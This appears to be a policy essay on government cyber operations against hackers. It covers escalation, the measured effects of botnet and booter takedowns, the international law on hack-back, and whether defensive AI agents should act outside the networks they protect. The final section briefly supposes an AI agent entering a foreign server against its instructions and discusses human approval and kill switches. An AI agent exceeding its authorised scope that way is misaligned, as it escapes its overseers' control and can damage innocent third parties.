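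Israel's strike on Hamas in May 2019 is the main publicly known case of a military responding to hacking with bombing. Israel said that it had blocked an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already exchanging air strikes and hundreds of rockets that weekend, and the building was empty because Israeli forces had given a warning. Some commentators still saw the strike as a new stage in cyber conflict.

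*Managing Escalation* goes further and calls the strike de-escalatory in that context. That seems generous, since bombing a building is still an act of force, and by its own account Israel had already stopped the cyberattack. The strike shows that hackers can become targets during a war. It is weak evidence that a state would bomb another state's hackers in peacetime, because Hamas is not a state and could not have threatened Israel with a comparable response.

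After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's collective defense commitment, under which allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. It expelled Iranian diplomats instead.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Cyber Command also supported American forces in two military campaigns in 2026, the January raid in Venezuela and the war against Iran. The United States was already using armed force in both, so neither can show whether a cyber operation alone would have provoked escalation. Iran was responding to bombing, so its reaction reveals little about how it would respond to losing a few servers outside a war. Venezuela had no realistic way to strike back at the United States. Fischerkeller and Harknett limit their theory to competition below armed conflict, so these operations neither confirm nor refute it.

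The campaigns may still change how other governments interpret American intrusions. A cyber operation replaced an air strike in June 2019, but in 2026 cyber operations accompanied attacks. A government that finds American malware in its air defense network or power grid now has more reason to suspect that bombers will follow. This makes the misunderstanding that Buchanan and Cunningham describe more likely, which is a reason for presidents to keep control of intrusions into such systems even if they delegate operations against criminals' servers.

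Evidence from ordinary months would be more useful than evidence from either war. Cyber Command knows which operations its officers approved under delegated authority, and it often knows what the target did in the following weeks. The congressional committees that receive its quarterly briefings could ask it to compare the two, even if the public never sees the results.

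## Does disrupting attackers reduce attacks?

The case for acting early also assumes that a government will face fewer attacks after it disables attackers' servers. Researchers can test this more easily for criminals than for states. A botnet's control servers have to respond to the machines they control, and people who sell attacks have to advertise, so outsiders can watch both recover after a disruption.

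### TrickBot, autumn 2020

TrickBot began in 2016 as malware for draining bank accounts. It grew into a botnet of perhaps one to three million computers, and its operators, probably Russian speakers, rented access to other criminals. *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney, 2020) links the botnet to the September 2020 ransomware attack on Universal Health Services, which affected some 400 health care institutions in the United States and Britain. Officials also feared that someone would use the botnet to disrupt the November election.

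On September 22, someone with access to TrickBot's control system sent the infected computers a false configuration file. It replaced the control servers' addresses with one that points a computer back to itself, so the machines could no longer collect instructions. Intel 471, a security company that monitors the botnet by imitating infected machines, saw the control servers stop responding properly soon afterwards, but they were sending correct settings again later that day. Intel 471 thought it very likely that the operators had lost several thousand machines, which would be under 1 percent of a botnet of a million. The botnet also recovered from a similar attempt on October 1.

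KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that someone had also added millions of bogus victims to TrickBot's database. Four US officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was behind the disruption, and the command declined to comment.

Microsoft announced its own operation on October 12. According to The CyberWire, the company and its partners had not known about Cyber Command's. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent, by October 18. These included 62 of the 69 servers it first identified and 58 of the 59 that the operators then tried to add.

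On the day of Microsoft's announcement, Intel 471 had found no significant impact. TrickBot's operators were then listing 50 control server addresses. Only 19 of them worked, and only four of the 50 were on Microsoft's list. This finding and Microsoft's 94 percent figure can both be accurate, because Microsoft went back to court for further orders over the following week. But that figure counts only servers Microsoft knew about. TrickBot also had a fallback that let infected machines look up a new server through a decentralized naming system, which no single company controls.

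By late October, CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* reported encouraging signs. Microsoft believed the gang was concentrating on rebuilding instead of launching new attacks, and had turned to a competing criminal group to deliver its malware. Yet on October 24, phones and computer networks failed at three Minnesota hospitals, and reports quickly linked the incident to the gang, according to WIRED's *Inside Trickbot, Russia’s Notorious Ransomware Gang*. One attack does not prove that the disruption failed, since there might have been more attacks without it.

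The TrickBot takedown looks less effective over a longer period. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new TrickBot victims in the 11 months after it. TrickBot was the most prevalent malware family they tracked in May, June and September 2021. Police quarantined the Emotet botnet's malware on infected machines in January 2021. Emotet then stayed quiet for about ten months before it began to return with TrickBot's help. Intel 471 had predicted something like this difference between the two botnets, arguing that a significant disruption would have to remove the malware from infected computers as well as act against the servers and the people running them.

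Microsoft's figures are also relevant to the argument about speed. The company says it took less than three hours to find new servers, work out the legal route and disable them, and that one hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from it. Microsoft worked through courts and cooperative providers. Cyber Command could reach infected machines in many countries at once, but the operators undid most of its work within a day.

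### LockBit, 2024

LockBit's operators supplied ransomware to outside hackers, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. The National Crime Agency, the British police agency that led the case, says in *Operation Cronos* that the group was responsible for 25 percent of ransomware attacks in the year before the takedown. On February 19, 2024, Trend Micro saw LockBit's websites go down and return an hour later with a police notice. According to Black Kite, a security company, the operation took down 34 servers in several countries.

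*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of other police takedowns, notes that LockBit resurfaced a week after its takedown. That is weak evidence of how far the group had recovered, because a gang can announce its return as soon as it has a website. BestHub's *Operation Cronos*, a secondhand account, says that only 69 of 194 affiliates came back. Even if that is right, the others did not necessarily stop attacking people. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that affiliates had moved to new schemes or begun working independently. A fall in LockBit's attacks would therefore overstate the benefit to victims unless ransomware attacks overall fell too.

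Some benefits of disruption do not appear in attack counts. The police recovered decryption keys, and the commentator Peter Bassill writes that some victims got their data back without paying. A key would help the hospital in the invented case more than a disabled server would. Investigators also publicly named the group's alleged leader in May 2024, and Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes the later arrest of a suspected developer on vacation.

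### Attack-for-hire services

The most careful measurements concern a less serious crime, the use of booters, which are websites that flood a chosen target with traffic for a few dollars a month. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. There are many booters and hundreds of thousands of attacks, so researchers can use statistics instead of anecdotes.

Booters often use reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run honeypots that imitate such servers. The requests show who is under attack, but not who ordered it. Every week, the researchers also copy the running totals of attacks that many booters advertise.

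Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), compared the weekly totals with what they would have expected without police action. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + d × D

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the underlying growth, and *season* adjusts for the time of year. *D* is 1 during the weeks when an operation seems to have had an effect, and 0 otherwise. *d* measures that effect, and e^d − 1 converts it into a percentage change. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. The researchers estimated *d* at −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68, so there were about 32 percent fewer attacks than expected. They estimated that the effect lasted ten weeks, although Vu and colleagues later wrote that attacks recovered in about six.

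Vu and colleagues studied a larger campaign with two waves of seizures. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Of these, 25 returned, typically within a day, but they attracted 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December, and all 11 returned.

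The researchers counted attacks using two sets of honeypots, alerts from customers of the network security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals. They summarized the first wave's effect as a 20 to 40 percent cut in global attacks that lasted at most about six weeks. They found no statistically significant effect from the second wave. The table compares the first wave with the previous Christmas, when there was no similar takedown. Its last two columns convert the published coefficients using the formula above, with the 95 percent range in brackets.

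| Data | Weekly attacks before and after | Change linked to first wave | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62 to −3) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63 to −13) | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, reflection-type traffic | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26 to −4) | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20 to −5) | −9%, not significant |

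All four datasets show a fall in attacks, so an error in any one of them would matter less. But the ranges are wide, and the Cambridge honeypot data are compatible with almost no effect.

### How to read such figures

The Christmas column is the hardest part of this evidence to interpret, because in two of the four datasets attacks fell about as much in a winter without a takedown as in the winter with one. Police like to act just before Christmas because attacks often rise over the school holidays, but this timing makes the effect of a takedown harder to separate from the season. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may combine several causes and is best read as an upper bound. They still attribute part of the fall to the seizures, because attacks fell in every dataset in 2022 and Netscout's count reached its lowest level then.

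A second problem is that the researchers chose the length of each effect after looking at the data. In the 2019 study, they found the periods when attacks dropped unusually far and then matched them to news events. In a year with many police announcements, some matches could be coincidences. Fitting the window to the deepest part of a drop also makes the drop look larger. Collier and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect for similar reasons.

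Ideally, researchers would compare disrupted attackers with similar ones left alone, but this is seldom possible because booters serve customers worldwide and a seizure affects the whole market. A British advertising campaign allowed a closer comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements, shown only in Britain, warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed after the campaign ended. Some other difference between the two countries that year might explain the result, but it is better evidence than a drop with no comparison. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds.

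The longest effect in the 2019 study also came without a server seizure. In October 2016 the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section after a call from an FBI agent. Attacks fell about 30 percent below the expected level for 13 weeks, probably because customers had more trouble finding a working service.

The data used to measure attacks can also hide displacement. After the 2018 seizures, the honeypots recorded a flattening trend, while the booters' own totals continued to grow from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think that booters were moving to attacks sent directly from botnets, which honeypots cannot detect. Attackers may also change targets. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, recorded attacks fell by 21 percent worldwide for three weeks but rose by 146 percent in the Netherlands, presumably in retaliation.

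Whoever reports on an operation chooses what to count. Police announcements tend to list domains, servers and arrests, which are easy to verify but do not measure reductions in crime. When it published its own figures, Microsoft warned about "potentially misleading simplified snapshots". Security companies have less reason to exaggerate a rival's success, but they sell protection, so they do not gain by declaring a threat over. The Cambridge-led team found that the second wave of the booter campaign achieved little. This finding is more credible because some of the team worked with the police on the campaign and hosted the notices on the seized sites.

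### Cost and delay as the aim

Defenders of disruption reply that these studies set the wrong standard. Chesney says Cyber Command's doctrine values "friction", the time, money and staff an adversary must spend on recovery. He suggested that each time TrickBot's operators regained control of their botnet, they might also restore the access Cyber Command needed to disrupt it again. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the 2025 study published on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, similarly says that short disruptions waste operators' time and are useful during school holidays.

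Temporary disruption is a reasonable aim when the harm is concentrated in a short period. Cyber Command's 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency had to work for about a day. Disrupting the hospital's attackers for a few hours might save some of its files. But a fall of 20 to 40 percent for six weeks removes only about 2 to 5 percent of a year's attacks, so an agency that wanted a lasting reduction would have to repeat the operation many times.

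Repeated operations might also become less effective. The median booter that came back took 19 hours to do so after the first wave and 42 hours after the second, so recovery became slower overall. But the time between registering a new domain and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two, which suggests that operators had learned to prepare. These groups are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

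Agencies can, at least in principle, measure how much they slow attackers down. After somebody leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang that often used TrickBot, KrebsOnSecurity found that gaps in the logs roughly matched disruptions by police, companies and intelligence agencies, as well as quiet periods when the gang rebuilt its network and dismissed junior staff as a precaution. An agency with such records could estimate how many working days a gang lost to each operation and compare that with the days its own staff spent on it. It would also need to count attacks by all gangs, because a rival that hires the dismissed staff may carry out more attacks and offset any reduction.

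A government could create the missing comparison group by choosing at random which gangs to disrupt first. If it had prepared operations against 20 similar gangs, it could disrupt ten and compare the two groups' attacks over the next two months. It would have to exclude urgent cases, and the results would be less clear if attackers moved from the disrupted gangs to the others. The comparison would still be stronger evidence than a fall in attacks just before Christmas.

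Defend forward is harder to evaluate than a campaign against booters. Rudd's count of more than a hundred hunt-forward deployments measures effort, and Chatham House's finding about instability concerns a different risk. A fall in detected Russian or Chinese intrusions could mean that there were fewer intrusions or that the intruders had become better at hiding. Security companies could run a narrower test with the malware samples that Cyber Command publishes after some missions. They could measure how soon each tool disappears from victims' networks, how long the same group takes to replace it, and whether that delay grows or shrinks with each disclosure.

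## What international law allows, and what cannot be decided in advance

Taking the server offline for a few hours might save some of the hospital's files, even if the gang recovered the next day. But the server is in the Netherlands, and international law governs what the United States owes that country. Neither Congress nor the president can decide those obligations alone, and they are the same whether the president approved the operation himself or an officer relied on standing authority.

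Government lawyers usually start from the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted them to restate the customary rules, and they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrong when an act counts as its own and breaks an obligation it owes to another state. Of the circumstances that excuse such an act, four matter for cyber operations: consent, self-defense, countermeasures and necessity. An operation needs an excuse only if it breaks an obligation, and governments disagree about how often that happens.

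### Is entering a foreign network a breach in itself?

States broadly agree that international law prohibits force and coercion. According to Ney (2020), in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Pentagon lawyers consider whether an operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Coercion means taking away another government's choice in matters it may decide for itself. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of altering vote counts. Locking a port's computers purely for money would not be coercion, because the attacker is not trying to change government policy. Briefly disabling the Dutch server would probably violate neither prohibition, since it should injure nobody and would not aim to change anything the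 Dutch government does.

Governments disagree about operations that fall short of both. American agents who walked into the Dutch data center and unplugged the server would clearly violate Dutch sovereignty, but governments dispute whether agents who disabled it remotely from Maryland would too.

Britain has taken the most permissive position. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as attorney general, Wright (2018) called sovereignty fundamental but denied that it creates a separate ban on interfering with another state's networks. On this view, an intrusion that involves neither force nor coercion needs no legal justification.

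Ney came close to the British position two years later. He argued that a customary rule exists only if states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. He saw no such practice against unauthorized operations below the two thresholds, and many governments had stayed silent about publicly known intrusions into their networks. He also compared cyber operations to espionage, which states punish under their own laws but which, in the American view, international law does not forbid. He said that Pentagon lawyers still take sovereignty into account.

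Silence is weak evidence, however, because a government may say nothing if it cannot prove who broke in, or if it breaks into other people's networks itself. The comparison with espionage also fits reading the server better than disabling it, and Ney accepted that operations unlike espionage may need closer scrutiny.

Unlike Britain, France considers unauthorized state operations a violation of sovereignty, according to Olejnik, a researcher who summarized the French defense ministry's 2019 paper on the subject. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, also treats sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can break. Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* does not object to the rule's wording, because force and coercion already violate sovereignty, but it criticizes the experts' more ambitious commentary.

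Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, thinks an operation violates sovereignty if it infringes another state's territory seriously enough, or if it interferes with or takes over a government's own functions. He and Liis Vihul defend this position in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* against the view that sovereignty is only a "baseline principle" behind other rules. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) found it unclear whether every unauthorized intrusion violates sovereignty or only those above some threshold.

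By 2020 Schmitt could list the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland and the Czech Republic as agreeing with France that the rule exists, and Britain as the only state that had publicly denied it outright. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine also accepts the rule. Schmitt mentions a British reservation on this point but no American one. That is hard to reconcile with Ney's speech, although military doctrine is not a formal legal position. The American view has also developed. The Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023) notes a 2021 submission to UN experts and a speech by a later Pentagon general counsel, Caroline Krass, that built on it.

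Both positions have drawbacks for the states that hold them. Britain may carry out a minor intrusion without a legal justification, but it cannot claim that a minor intrusion against it broke international law. France has to justify its own intrusions, but gains a legal right to respond to intrusions by others.

In the hospital case, Washington could sincerely consider a four-hour disruption lawful while the Netherlands considered it unlawful. Schmitt's second test could also create legal problems for the FBI abroad. If its agents deleted malware from hijacked routers in Brazil, they might violate Brazilian sovereignty even if they damaged nothing, because enforcing criminal law there is the Brazilian government's job.

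### Consent and self-defense

If the Dutch government permits an operation, it has no legal grounds to complain as long as the operators stay within the terms of its permission. Cyber Command's hunt-forward missions depend on such consent. Governments can also consent years ahead. For example, the Netherlands and the United States could agree that either may isolate a ransomware control server in the other's territory for up to 12 hours, provided it tells the national police at once.

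Before any attack, such an agreement would settle the type of target, the permitted effect and the required notice. It would not cover the hijacked routers unless all 30 countries signed similar agreements, and the governments that shelter gangs would be the least likely to sign. The hosting company cannot waive its government's rights, although it can switch off its own machine without any American operation.

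Self-defense can excuse much more, including force, but only in response to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. According to Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for the NATO-accredited center CCDCOE, the Tallinn experts counted cyber operations as armed attacks if they kill or seriously injure a number of people or cause significant physical damage. They excluded spying, theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services, and could not agree about operations that cause severe economic harm without physical damage.

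Governments also disagree about which cyberattacks justify self-defense. France would include those that cause considerable economic damage. The United States claims that the right of self-defense potentially applies to any unlawful use of force, however small. Wright said that attacks on essential medical services could be prohibited interventions or even armed attacks.

Stroppa found no state or international organization that had publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack. Ransomware at one hospital would be an unlikely first case unless patients died, and at 3 a.m. nobody would know how many patients it would harm.

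It also matters whether the gang works for a state. The ICJ has limited self-defense to attacks by a state or on its behalf. France agrees, while the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Israel, Italy and Poland accept self-defense against independent groups. Many governments that accept it, including the United States, do so only if the country where the group operates is unwilling or unable to stop it. The Dutch police would be willing but might be unable to act before the hospital lost its files. An official could not reasonably claim they were unable without asking them or having good grounds to think that a call would be useless.

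### Countermeasures against a state

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act. Schmitt says that hacking back against another state's operation could qualify. Articles 49 to 53 set the main conditions:

- The target state must already have broken an obligation, and the countermeasure may set aside only obligations owed to that state.
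- The aim must be to make the target state stop or repair the harm, not to punish it.
- The victim may suspend its obligations only temporarily and must, as far as possible, choose measures that allow it to resume them.
- The countermeasure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- Its effects must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", in the words of the United Nations text, which also takes into account how serious the wrong was.
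- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.
- The victim must stop once the other state complies.

Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf.

A short disruption easily meets several of these conditions. Operators can reconnect a server they isolated for four hours, but they may be unable to restore one they wiped unless they kept a copy. According to Stroppa, most of the Tallinn experts thought a state may choose any reversible measure, while a few wanted it to choose the one least likely to worsen the dispute.

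Requiring notice before countermeasures seems to suit cyber operations badly, since a warned attacker can move to another server. Governments have largely found legal arguments for avoiding this problem. Wright denied that Britain must always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, because doing so could expose secret capabilities. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* quotes the French government as reserving the right to take countermeasures and saying it can respond without publicly naming the attacker. Canada, Israel and Norway have also discussed urgent countermeasures in their published positions.

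The greater obstacle is proving that a state is responsible. Ney said it was "common" for the Pentagon not to know, in the time it has to respond, whether an operation violates international law and which state is behind it. He accepted that countermeasures would then be unavailable.

A government that guesses wrong is also liable for its mistake. The International Law Commission wrote that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed. Some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, because states need to be able to defend themselves. Schmitt sides with the majority, since otherwise the innocent state would have no right to compensation for the damage. By that standard, a country that had unlawfully struck North Korean computers over Olympic Destroyer would have owed North Korea reparations, however convincing the forged evidence looked.

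The sovereignty dispute matters so much to Cyber Command because of these difficulties. If countermeasures are often unavailable in time, many defend-forward operations are lawful only if entering a foreign network breaks no rule of international law. A government that accepted the French position would need consent or some other legal excuse far more often to act quickly abroad.

An operation's legality can also depend on its purpose. The rules on countermeasures allow a state to disrupt an intelligence service's servers to make it stop a current attack. If the service is no longer breaking the law, disrupting its servers only to create the "friction" that Cyber Command's doctrine values is harder to justify as a countermeasure.

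The server's location causes another difficulty. Even if investigators proved that Russian intelligence had ordered the hospital attack, a countermeasure could excuse the United States only for breaking an obligation to Russia, not one to the Netherlands. In an example from Schmitt, a lawful countermeasure spreads into a third state and permanently disables equipment there, which violates that state's sovereignty. Attackers usually work through other countries to hide, so a countermeasure aimed at the machines they use will often infringe the rights of a state that did nothing wrong.

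### Gangs and the countries they work from

States may take countermeasures only against other states, and most ransomware gangs do not act for one. Under Article 8, a group's conduct counts as a state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government's mere tolerance of a gang does not meet this test.

President Trump's August 2026 program includes a presumption that a gang is independent of any state. An official who relies on that presumption can hardly claim that the operation is a countermeasure against a state that directed the gang.

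Lawyers can instead rely on the duties of the country the gang works from. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about British warships that struck mines off Albania, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The Tallinn experts applied this principle, which they call due diligence, to hacking in Rules 6 and 7 of their manual. A government that knows about a gang's servers and could stop them but does nothing may itself be breaking international law. Schmitt suggests that the victim state might then be able to direct a countermeasure at the gang.

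This argument assumes that due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations, which some governments doubt. It also depends on what the other government knows. At 3 a.m. the Dutch authorities have probably never heard of the server, so they have not failed in any duty. A call from Washington would tell them, and they would then need a reasonable time to respond. The case is much stronger against a government that has ignored detailed requests about the same gang for months, and an embassy can build that record long before the next attack.

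### Necessity

Necessity is the only one of these excuses that lets a state infringe the rights of an innocent state without its permission, and it applies even when the attacker is unidentified. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states affected or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped create the situation, and Schmitt adds that necessity does not permit the use of force.

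These conditions fit the hospital case better than the conditions for countermeasures do. The Netherlands has done nothing wrong, the gang is unidentified, and briefly interrupting one rented server would hardly impair an essential Dutch interest. But a lawyer would still need convincing answers about the threat and the alternatives.

One hospital may not be an essential interest of the United States. Schmitt notes that the law does not define the term, and that the test depends on the interest at stake, not on whether a government has labeled the building critical infrastructure. The 2020 attack that spread across some 400 health care institutions would be a stronger case than an attack on one hospital that can send its patients elsewhere.

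The operation must also be the only way to avert the danger. If the hosting company answers its emergency line, or the Dutch police can switch the server off within the hour, the Americans cannot claim necessity. They also cannot claim it if the ransomware no longer needs instructions from the server, because the operation would not protect anyone.

The emergency clause in President Obama's PPD-20 had a similar structure, with tests for the danger and the alternatives. Obama could delegate the power to apply those tests but could not apply them before an emergency arose.

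### When a company's operation is the state's act

These rules still apply when a government hires a company to carry out an operation. Companies in the August program work under federal contracts, with written approval and official supervision, so their approved operations would almost certainly count as acts of the United States under Article 8. The White House also presents these operations as federal law enforcement. That may help the companies under American hacking law, but it would make it difficult for the United States to tell the Dutch government that a company had acted alone.

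A state's responsibility is less certain if a company exceeds its approval, for instance by wiping a server it was only allowed to watch. Article 7 makes a state responsible even for unauthorized acts if its law has empowered the company to exercise governmental authority and the company was acting in that role. If the company is simply a contractor following instructions, the state may be able to argue that the unauthorized act was not its own, though this argument is weaker the more closely officials controlled the operation. The program could plausibly fall into either category. Its rule that companies must stop and report any overreach would limit the damage but would not remove any responsibility that had already arisen.

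A hospital that hacks back on its own initiative does not act for the United States, unless officials later adopt the operation as theirs. But if Congress legalized hack-back, the Netherlands could accuse the United States of breaching its duty of due diligence by knowingly letting its companies damage Dutch computers. The United States makes the same complaint about countries that harbor ransomware gangs.

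### Which conditions officials can settle beforehand

Ney said that Pentagon lawyers ask where the target of a proposed operation is, what the system is for, how operators will get in, what effects they will cause, and whether civilians or public services will suffer. An official can answer some of these questions for a class of operations, but others depend on the particular attack.

| Condition | What officials can settle in advance | What someone must find out at the time |
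|---|---|---|
| Consent | Which states agree, and to what | Whether the server is in one of those states |
| No use of force | A ban on destructive tools and physical effects | Whether the machine controls equipment that people depend on |
| Proportionality | A ceiling on the duration and number of machines | How much harm the attack is causing |
| Reversibility | A list of tested tools whose effects operators can undo | Whether this system will recover as expected |
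| Notice | Contacts, draft messages and the grounds for skipping notice | Whether a warning would defeat the operation |
| State responsibility | The standard of evidence, and findings about known campaigns | Who is behind this attack |
| Necessity | Which interests are essential, and which alternatives to try | Whether the peril is grave and imminent, and whether the alternatives would work in time |

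Officials can therefore set an operation's limits in advance more easily than they can determine whether there will be legal grounds to begin it. A four-hour limit keeps the harm to the Dutch server small, but it does not show that the Dutch police were unable to help. The Pentagon already sets some limits by policy. Ney said it applies law-of-war principles, such as distinguishing military targets from civilian ones, even to cyber operations outside armed conflict.

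A government can establish some of the missing facts in advance. If it has a standing agreement with the Netherlands, for example, an officer can check the server's location instead of debating necessity. A careful finding that a particular state is conducting a continuing campaign can support several countermeasures against that state, which is a legal reason to prefer delegations against named adversaries. The finding needs regular review in case the campaign has ended, because an officer who relied on an outdated finding would expose his government to the same liability as one who had guessed.

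Scholars disagree about how far this division rules out automated responses. Stroppa is the more skeptical. She argues that software can find the address of the attacking computer but lacks the judgment to decide whether an operation is unlawful, whether a state is responsible, and how strong a response would be proportionate. This is partly because, in her view, nobody can encode a qualitative judgment in a computer program. That argument is less persuasive now that language models can weigh mixed evidence, though not always reliably. She also argues that the relevant evidence may lie outside cyberspace, which would be a problem however capable the software is. Network logs would not show what an informant told the CIA or whether the Dutch police were already on their way.

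Schmitt sees no legal bar to automation itself. People program these systems and decide to use them, so the systems' acts are still acts of the state. He thinks a strict duty to give notice would prohibit automatic countermeasures, but that the exception for urgent cases could allow them, for example to protect critical infrastructure. He warns that a state would still be responsible for unintended damage, since violating another state's sovereignty does not require intent. He thinks the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is for the state to bear the consequences of mistakes.

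Stroppa does accept cautious automation of retorsion, the legal term for an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation and so needs no legal justification. Expelling a diplomat is the usual example, and refusing traffic from a foreign network at one's own border would normally be another. An automatic four-hour disruption of the Dutch server might also qualify if Britain is right in the unresolved dispute about sovereignty, but not if France is.

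## Should defensive AI agents act outside the networks they protect?

Software already makes some defensive decisions without waiting for a person, but almost all of them concern the defender's own network. AI agents have made it a practical question whether software should also make such decisions about other people's computers. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, so it can pursue an attacker as well as block one.

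### What software does without asking

In the hospital case, security software might detect at 3 a.m. that a computer in the billing office was encrypting files unusually fast. It could isolate the computer by cutting every network connection except the one technicians use to manage it. If the intruder was using a nurse's password, the software could also end her sessions and lock her account. Both steps take seconds, and staff can reverse them in the morning.

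Containment inside a hospital's own network can still hurt people. A doctor may need an account that the software has locked, and a computer that displays heart readings should probably stay connected even if an intruder is using it. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which machines the software must leave alone. It can do this because it knows what its machines do, which it would not know about an outside server in the Netherlands.

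American law sets much the same limit, since the 2015 information-sharing act does not cover measures that give a company unauthorized access to another party's systems. A company that told an agent to enter the Dutch server would be no better off legally than one that told an employee to do it. An agent that entered the server against instructions would be a harder case, because the main hacking offenses require intent.

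On November 30, 2026, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign that, according to MeriTalk, tells defenders to decide before an attack who can act in an emergency and to prepare to cut off an intruder who has taken over an account. This is predelegated authority inside a single organization. The FBI also recommends limiting what AI tools can do and requiring human approval for important decisions. Its six recommendations concern an organization's own systems, staff and suppliers, and none involves acting on an attacker's machine.

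### MonsterMind

In a 2014 interview with WIRED, Edward Snowden described the best-known plan for automatic counterattack, an NSA program called MonsterMind. According to the magazine's account, which Schneier quotes in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, the software would constantly look for traffic patterns that suggested a foreign cyberattack, block the attack from entering the country, and then fire back "with no human involvement".

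Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA built MonsterMind. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that Snowden described the program as "in the works" and that the agency declined to comment on specifics. WIRED's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* suggested only that the NSA could one day design the program to counterattack. Snowden did not specify whether a counterattack would disable the attacking computer or just the malicious tools on it.

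Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also said that the NSA would first need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the country from abroad. The plan would also have been hard to reconcile with PPD-20, then in force, because its emergency clause relied on an official's judgment.

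### The Army's agents

Army Cyber Command is introducing agents much more cautiously. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), it created Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for specific jobs, such as data engineer. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. It trains the agents in a sealed test environment before they work on the Army's part of the military network.

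Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the commander, said that the Army treats each agent like a beginner and loosens its restrictions as it learns, and that none had strayed so far. He also said that a human still checks all of their work, as MeriTalk (2026) reported from the same conference. The record therefore comes from supervised agents with narrow tasks and is weak evidence of what they would do alone. Eubank said the command also wants agents to support attacks on networks, so the human check matters for operations abroad as well.

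The Army's Project Griffin pilot is meant to give AI agents more freedom, but only on the Army's own network. Its solicitation asked for agents that could adjust firewalls and patch vulnerabilities on their own, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. The agents had to distinguish real threats from false positives and keep an audit trail, and operators needed a master kill switch and an undo function. In mid-October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

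In 2023, the Georgetown University research center CSET and its British partner judged that autonomous cyber defense was still years away. The Army is now funding small-scale trials of it.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that the agents would respond within limits set by a human operator. Officials are still deciding which actions to allow. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank asking, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" Pugh also said that the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time. That figure does not include false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks even with a better detector. An operator can undo a mistaken firewall change, but would probably find it much harder to reverse the damage if the agent had wiped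 a computer in another country.

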